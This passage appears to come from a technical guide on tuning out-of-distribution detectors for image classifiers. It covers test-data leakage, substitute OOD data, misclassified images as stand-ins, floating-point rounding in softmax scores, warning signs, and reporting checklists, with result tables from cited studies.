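The 80th percentile is worse than the 90th on all four measures, so nobody should choose it. Each of the other values suits some user:

| Requirement | Choice |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images can't arrive, and the system must catch wrong labels | No clipping |
| Error AUROC may fall by at most 2 points | 99 |
| Accuracy may fall by at most 0.5 points, and most OOD uploads are foxes and hares | 95 |
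| Accuracy may fall by at most 1 point, most OOD uploads are cars, and a separate score catches wrong labels | 90 |

The 95th percentile accepts 2 percentage points fewer of the lookalikes than the 90th but 6 points more of the plainly different images, so it accepts fewer OOD images overall only if lookalikes make up more than three quarters of them. With 400 lookalikes in the validation set, the 2-point difference could be due to chance. To check, the engineer can resample the images many times and count how often the 95th percentile still accepts fewer lookalikes. If neither value is clearly better, the milder treatment is the safer choice.

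Taking the labels from the unclipped features would keep accuracy at 90.0% for every value, but the 80th percentile would still be worse than the 90th on the other three measures.

Error AUROC can mislead when a method changes the predicted labels. Jaeger and colleagues found that ConfidNet had a higher error AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a better AURC on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073). A sweep that changes predicted labels should therefore include AURC or the risk at the planned coverage.

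### Tuning on OOD images

Tuning on a sample of the test OOD dataset gives the most optimistic results. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN this way, and Hsu and colleagues point out that the search covered 21 sizes of pixel change for each OOD dataset. A detector in use has a single setting for all inputs. Tuning and testing on different images from the same dataset still leaks information about the test data, because the two sets share classes and style.

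*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) compares this practice with a stricter protocol by Shafaei and colleagues, which tunes on one OOD dataset and tests on the others. The table shows AUROC for a DenseNet with house numbers (SVHN) as the test images. Brackets show standard deviations, over five training runs in the first results column and over both runs and tuning datasets in the second.

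| ID dataset | Detector | Tuned on house numbers | Tuned on other OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP (nothing to tune) | 90.3% (2.5) | 90.3% (2.5) |
| | ODIN | 95.1% (0.5) | 89.8% (5.1) |
| | Mahalanobis | 98.9% (0.4) | 82.9% (27.9) |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP (nothing to tune) | 77.4% (2.8) | 77.4% (2.8) |
| | ODIN | 91.6% (0.7) | 80.2% (5.9) |
| | Mahalanobis | 96.5% (0.7) | 68.9% (29.7) |

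(The paper's appendix describes house numbers as the tuning set in the second comparison. But MSP gets exactly the same result in both, so they are almost certainly the test set.)

Without the leak, the Mahalanobis detector goes from best to worst. Its standard deviation is large because some tuning datasets worked well and others failed completely. This version weights several layers of the network, so it has more parameters to fit to the wrong images than a detector that tunes only a single percentile.

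The problem persists with newer methods. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tuned several recent detectors on different OOD datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark, and the ranking of the detectors changed with the tuning dataset. An engineer with several OOD sources can check for this by tuning on all but one source, testing on the one left out, and repeating for each source. If the chosen value changes a lot, the result depends heavily on the tuning images.

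### Early attempts to avoid OOD data

Hsu and colleagues argued in 2020 that the space of possible OOD images is too large to cover, so any sample of it biases the detector. Generalized ODIN therefore tries six sizes of pixel change and keeps the one that raises held-out ID scores most, assuming that a large rise is enough to separate ID from OOD images. This rule doesn't measure the effect on OOD scores. It also can't be used to choose a temperature, because a higher temperature lowers the MSP of every image, so the rule would always select the lowest temperature available.

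They compared their results with those of the original ODIN, which had tuned on each test dataset. These are FPR95 values for DenseNets:

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | ODIN, tuned on test dataset | ODIN, no OOD data | Generalized ODIN, no OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| | SVHN | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
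| | SVHN | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN lost about 40 points without OOD data for tuning. On CIFAR-100, it did better on Tiny ImageNet without OOD data than with it, which is hard to explain as an effect of tuning. Hsu and colleagues took the results tuned with OOD data from another paper, so the networks probably differed and the comparison is only rough.

Generalized ODIN's retrained network did best in every row, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about one point lower. It did worse than MSP when only the classes were new. With half the classes of a photograph collection as ID and the other half as OOD, its AUROC was 69.8%, compared with 75.1% for MSP.

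The method of Techapanurak and colleagues needs no tuning after training. The network computes the cosine between an image's features and a learned direction for each class, and the largest cosine is the score. With house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC was 99.1% for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 96.9% for those trained on CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 1.3 points with a DenseNet and 2.5 with a Wide ResNet, so they suggest using a second, ordinary network to assign labels when that loss matters.

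A detection method with no parameter to tune can still benefit from test data leaking into its design. In one set of Wide ResNet tests on CIFAR-100, removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from the last layer raised AUROC from 91.3% to 95.8%. These tests used Tiny ImageNet images that also appear in the final comparison. If such results guided the design, the test images influenced it just as they would influence a tuned parameter.

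### Tuning with ID data alone

An engineer who has no OOD images can still measure accuracy and error AUROC, and use them to find the strongest treatment that stays within the limits. These measures don't show whether the treatment improves detection, so the engineer needs some substitute for unfamiliar images to test that.

Mondal and colleagues make one from the training classes:

1. Withhold a few classes at random and train a new network on the rest.
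2. Treat images of the withheld classes as OOD.
3. Repeat this with other random choices of classes.
4. Find the parameters that work best on average across these networks.
5. Use those parameters with the original network.

The withheld classes come from the same source as the others, so the detector can make little use of style to tell them apart. For detectors with many parameters, Mondal and colleagues report consistently better results with withheld classes than with simpler substitutes, either random noise or ID images altered to fool the network. For detectors with few parameters, all three gave comparable results, so the extra training is hard to justify when setting a single percentile.

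The method suits classifiers with many classes. Withholding rabbits from the pet classifier leaves only cats and dogs, and with two classes a temperature has no effect on the ranking. It is also unclear how many classes to withhold. Mondal and colleagues choose the number that gives the best result on fresh simulated data, but this may favour the easiest task. They choose the noise level for the simpler substitutes in a similar way.

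Artificial OOD images can be good enough for choosing the parameter when performance isn't very sensitive to it. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses images synthesised from ID data to choose how many logits its score includes, and reports getting nearly the same number as with real OOD datasets. The best number was 19 for 100 classes and 195 for 1,000, so always using 20% of the classes would have worked about as well.

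### Misclassified images as stand-ins

Every validation set contains images that the classifier gets wrong. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor used these misclassified images in place of OOD images, but only to set the threshold. They chose the value that best separated correctly classified from misclassified CIFAR-10 images, then applied it to OOD images.

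The resulting threshold was higher than the best one for OOD images in every test, so the detector rejected more ID images than necessary. Detection error, the average of the error rates on ID and OOD images, rose by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points with MSP and by 0.9 to 1.8 points with a confidence value that the network had learned to output. On a DenseNet, the learned confidence had a lower error than MSP when the threshold was set on OOD images (10.9% against 11.6%) but a higher error when it was set on misclassified images (12.7% against 11.8%).

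Choosing a score or a parameter this way is riskier, because the engineer would be selecting the best error detector. In the constructed sweep, the best error detector uses no clipping and has the worst far-OOD result. The engineer would also reject GRAM, whose error AUROC was close to 50% in the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, even though it was one of the most reliable OOD detectors across training recipes.

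Misclassified validation images are appropriate stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs when the detector's purpose is to catch the classifier's wrong labels. There may be few of them, though, since a classifier with 98% accuracy mislabels only 100 of 5,000 validation images.

### What recent studies do

Most current studies tune on a validation set that contains both ID and OOD images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) sets aside 1,000 ID test images for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet, and uses OOD validation and test sets that share no classes. Mondal and colleagues note that some benchmarks take their OOD validation images from the test datasets, so some information about the test data still leaks into tuning.

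Krumpl and colleagues followed the OpenOOD protocol and searched again for each of their 56 classifiers. They argue that default values, which usually come from an ordinarily trained network, could bias a comparison of training recipes. Their January 2026 study published these ranges:

| Detector | Parameter | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Temperature | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 |
| | Size of pixel change | 0.0014, 0.0028 |
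| ReAct | Clipping percentile | 70, 80, 85, 90, 95, 99 |
| ASH, SCALE | Percentile | 65 to 95 in steps of 5 |
| KNN | Which nearest neighbour | 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 |
| DICE (drops weights in the last layer) | Percentile | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 |
| MSP, max-logit, energy, GRAM | None | |

These ranges are a reasonable starting point, but none of the percentile ranges includes a value that turns the method off. This may have affected the result on the most accurate classifier tested, where ReAct did worse than max-logit.

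The ranges searched also differ between papers. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tries 80 combinations of two parameters for its own method but only three percentiles for ReAct (90, 95 and 99). Because the selection uses validation images, the larger search doesn't automatically inflate the test result. But on some of the ten ImageNet networks, ReAct may work better with a percentile below 90, which the search didn't include.

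### Rounding errors

A sweep can also give wrong results because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by about 17. Images with leads of 18 and 25 then get the same score, although the first image's exact probability is about 1,000 times further from 1.

Jaeger and colleagues discovered the effect when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space, and then found that 32 bits weren't always enough either. These are their results for MSP with a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10:

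| Precision | Scores rounded to 1 | Error AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.95 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% | 3.48 |
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% | 7.61 |

The classifier and its labels are the same in every row, so a comparison in 32-bit arithmetic would have made MSP look nine points worse at finding errors than it is. The convolutional networks, which were less confident, lost almost nothing at 32 bits.

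FPR95 doesn't show the problem, because its threshold is at the 5th percentile of ID scores. Ties at the top leave FPR95 unchanged as long as fewer than 95% of those scores round to 1.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. The conversion is the cleaner remedy, because a temperature can itself change the ranking. Another option is to compute

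$$-\log \sum_{j \neq k^*} \exp(-\Delta_j)$$

where $\Delta_j$ is again the top logit's lead over logit $j$. This ranks images exactly as MSP does and has no upper limit to round to.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The best value lies at the end of the range | The range is too narrow | Extend it, and include "off" |
| Each OOD dataset has its own parameter value | Tuning on the test data | Fix one value and test on a new source |
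| Test results are much worse than validation results | A lucky choice, or unrepresentative OOD validation images | Tune with one source left out at a time |
| Detection is near perfect on one OOD source | A processing artefact, such as the two-pixel black frame that Techapanurak and colleagues found around widely used cropped images | Inspect the borders, and process ID images the same way |
| AUROC is far below 50% | A reversed sign, or a score that favours OOD images | Look at the scores of a few known images |
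| OOD AUROC rises, but correct ID images are no better separated from OOD images | Mislabelled ID images now score higher | Measure error AUROC |
| Error AUROC rises while accuracy falls | The new mistakes are easy to detect | Compare AURC or the risk at the planned coverage |
| Many scores equal exactly 1 | Rounding | Count the ties and repeat in 64-bit arithmetic |
| The detector accepts far more or less than 95% of new ID images | An outdated threshold, or ID images that have changed | Recompute the threshold on recent ID images |

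### What to report

Detection results can vary much more between training runs than classification results. When Techapanurak and colleagues trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 five times, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for accuracy and 6.4 points for the AUROC of MSP on resized Tiny ImageNet images, which is larger than many of the differences between detectors. Jaeger and colleagues averaged five runs on most datasets and ten on the tissue scans, where a convolutional network's results were especially volatile. When two scores are computed on the same networks, the difference between them within each run is more informative than two separate averages.

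A report on a detector should include:

- the exact formula of the score, its sign and the numerical precision
- the chosen parameter value, every value tried and the results for each, including those with the method switched off
- the ID and OOD images used for tuning, the measure that decided the choice, and any classes or sources they share with the test images
- the group that the 95% in FPR95 refers to, the images that set the threshold, and the share of ID test images accepted at that threshold
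- FPR95 and AUROC for each kind of OOD image, with the number of images and the method of checking for known objects
- AUROC for correct against misclassified ID images, and for each of these groups against OOD images
- accuracy before and after any change to the classifier
- the risk at the planned coverage, with the assumed share of OOD images
- the number of training runs, the mean and standard deviation over them, and whether each run had its own parameter search
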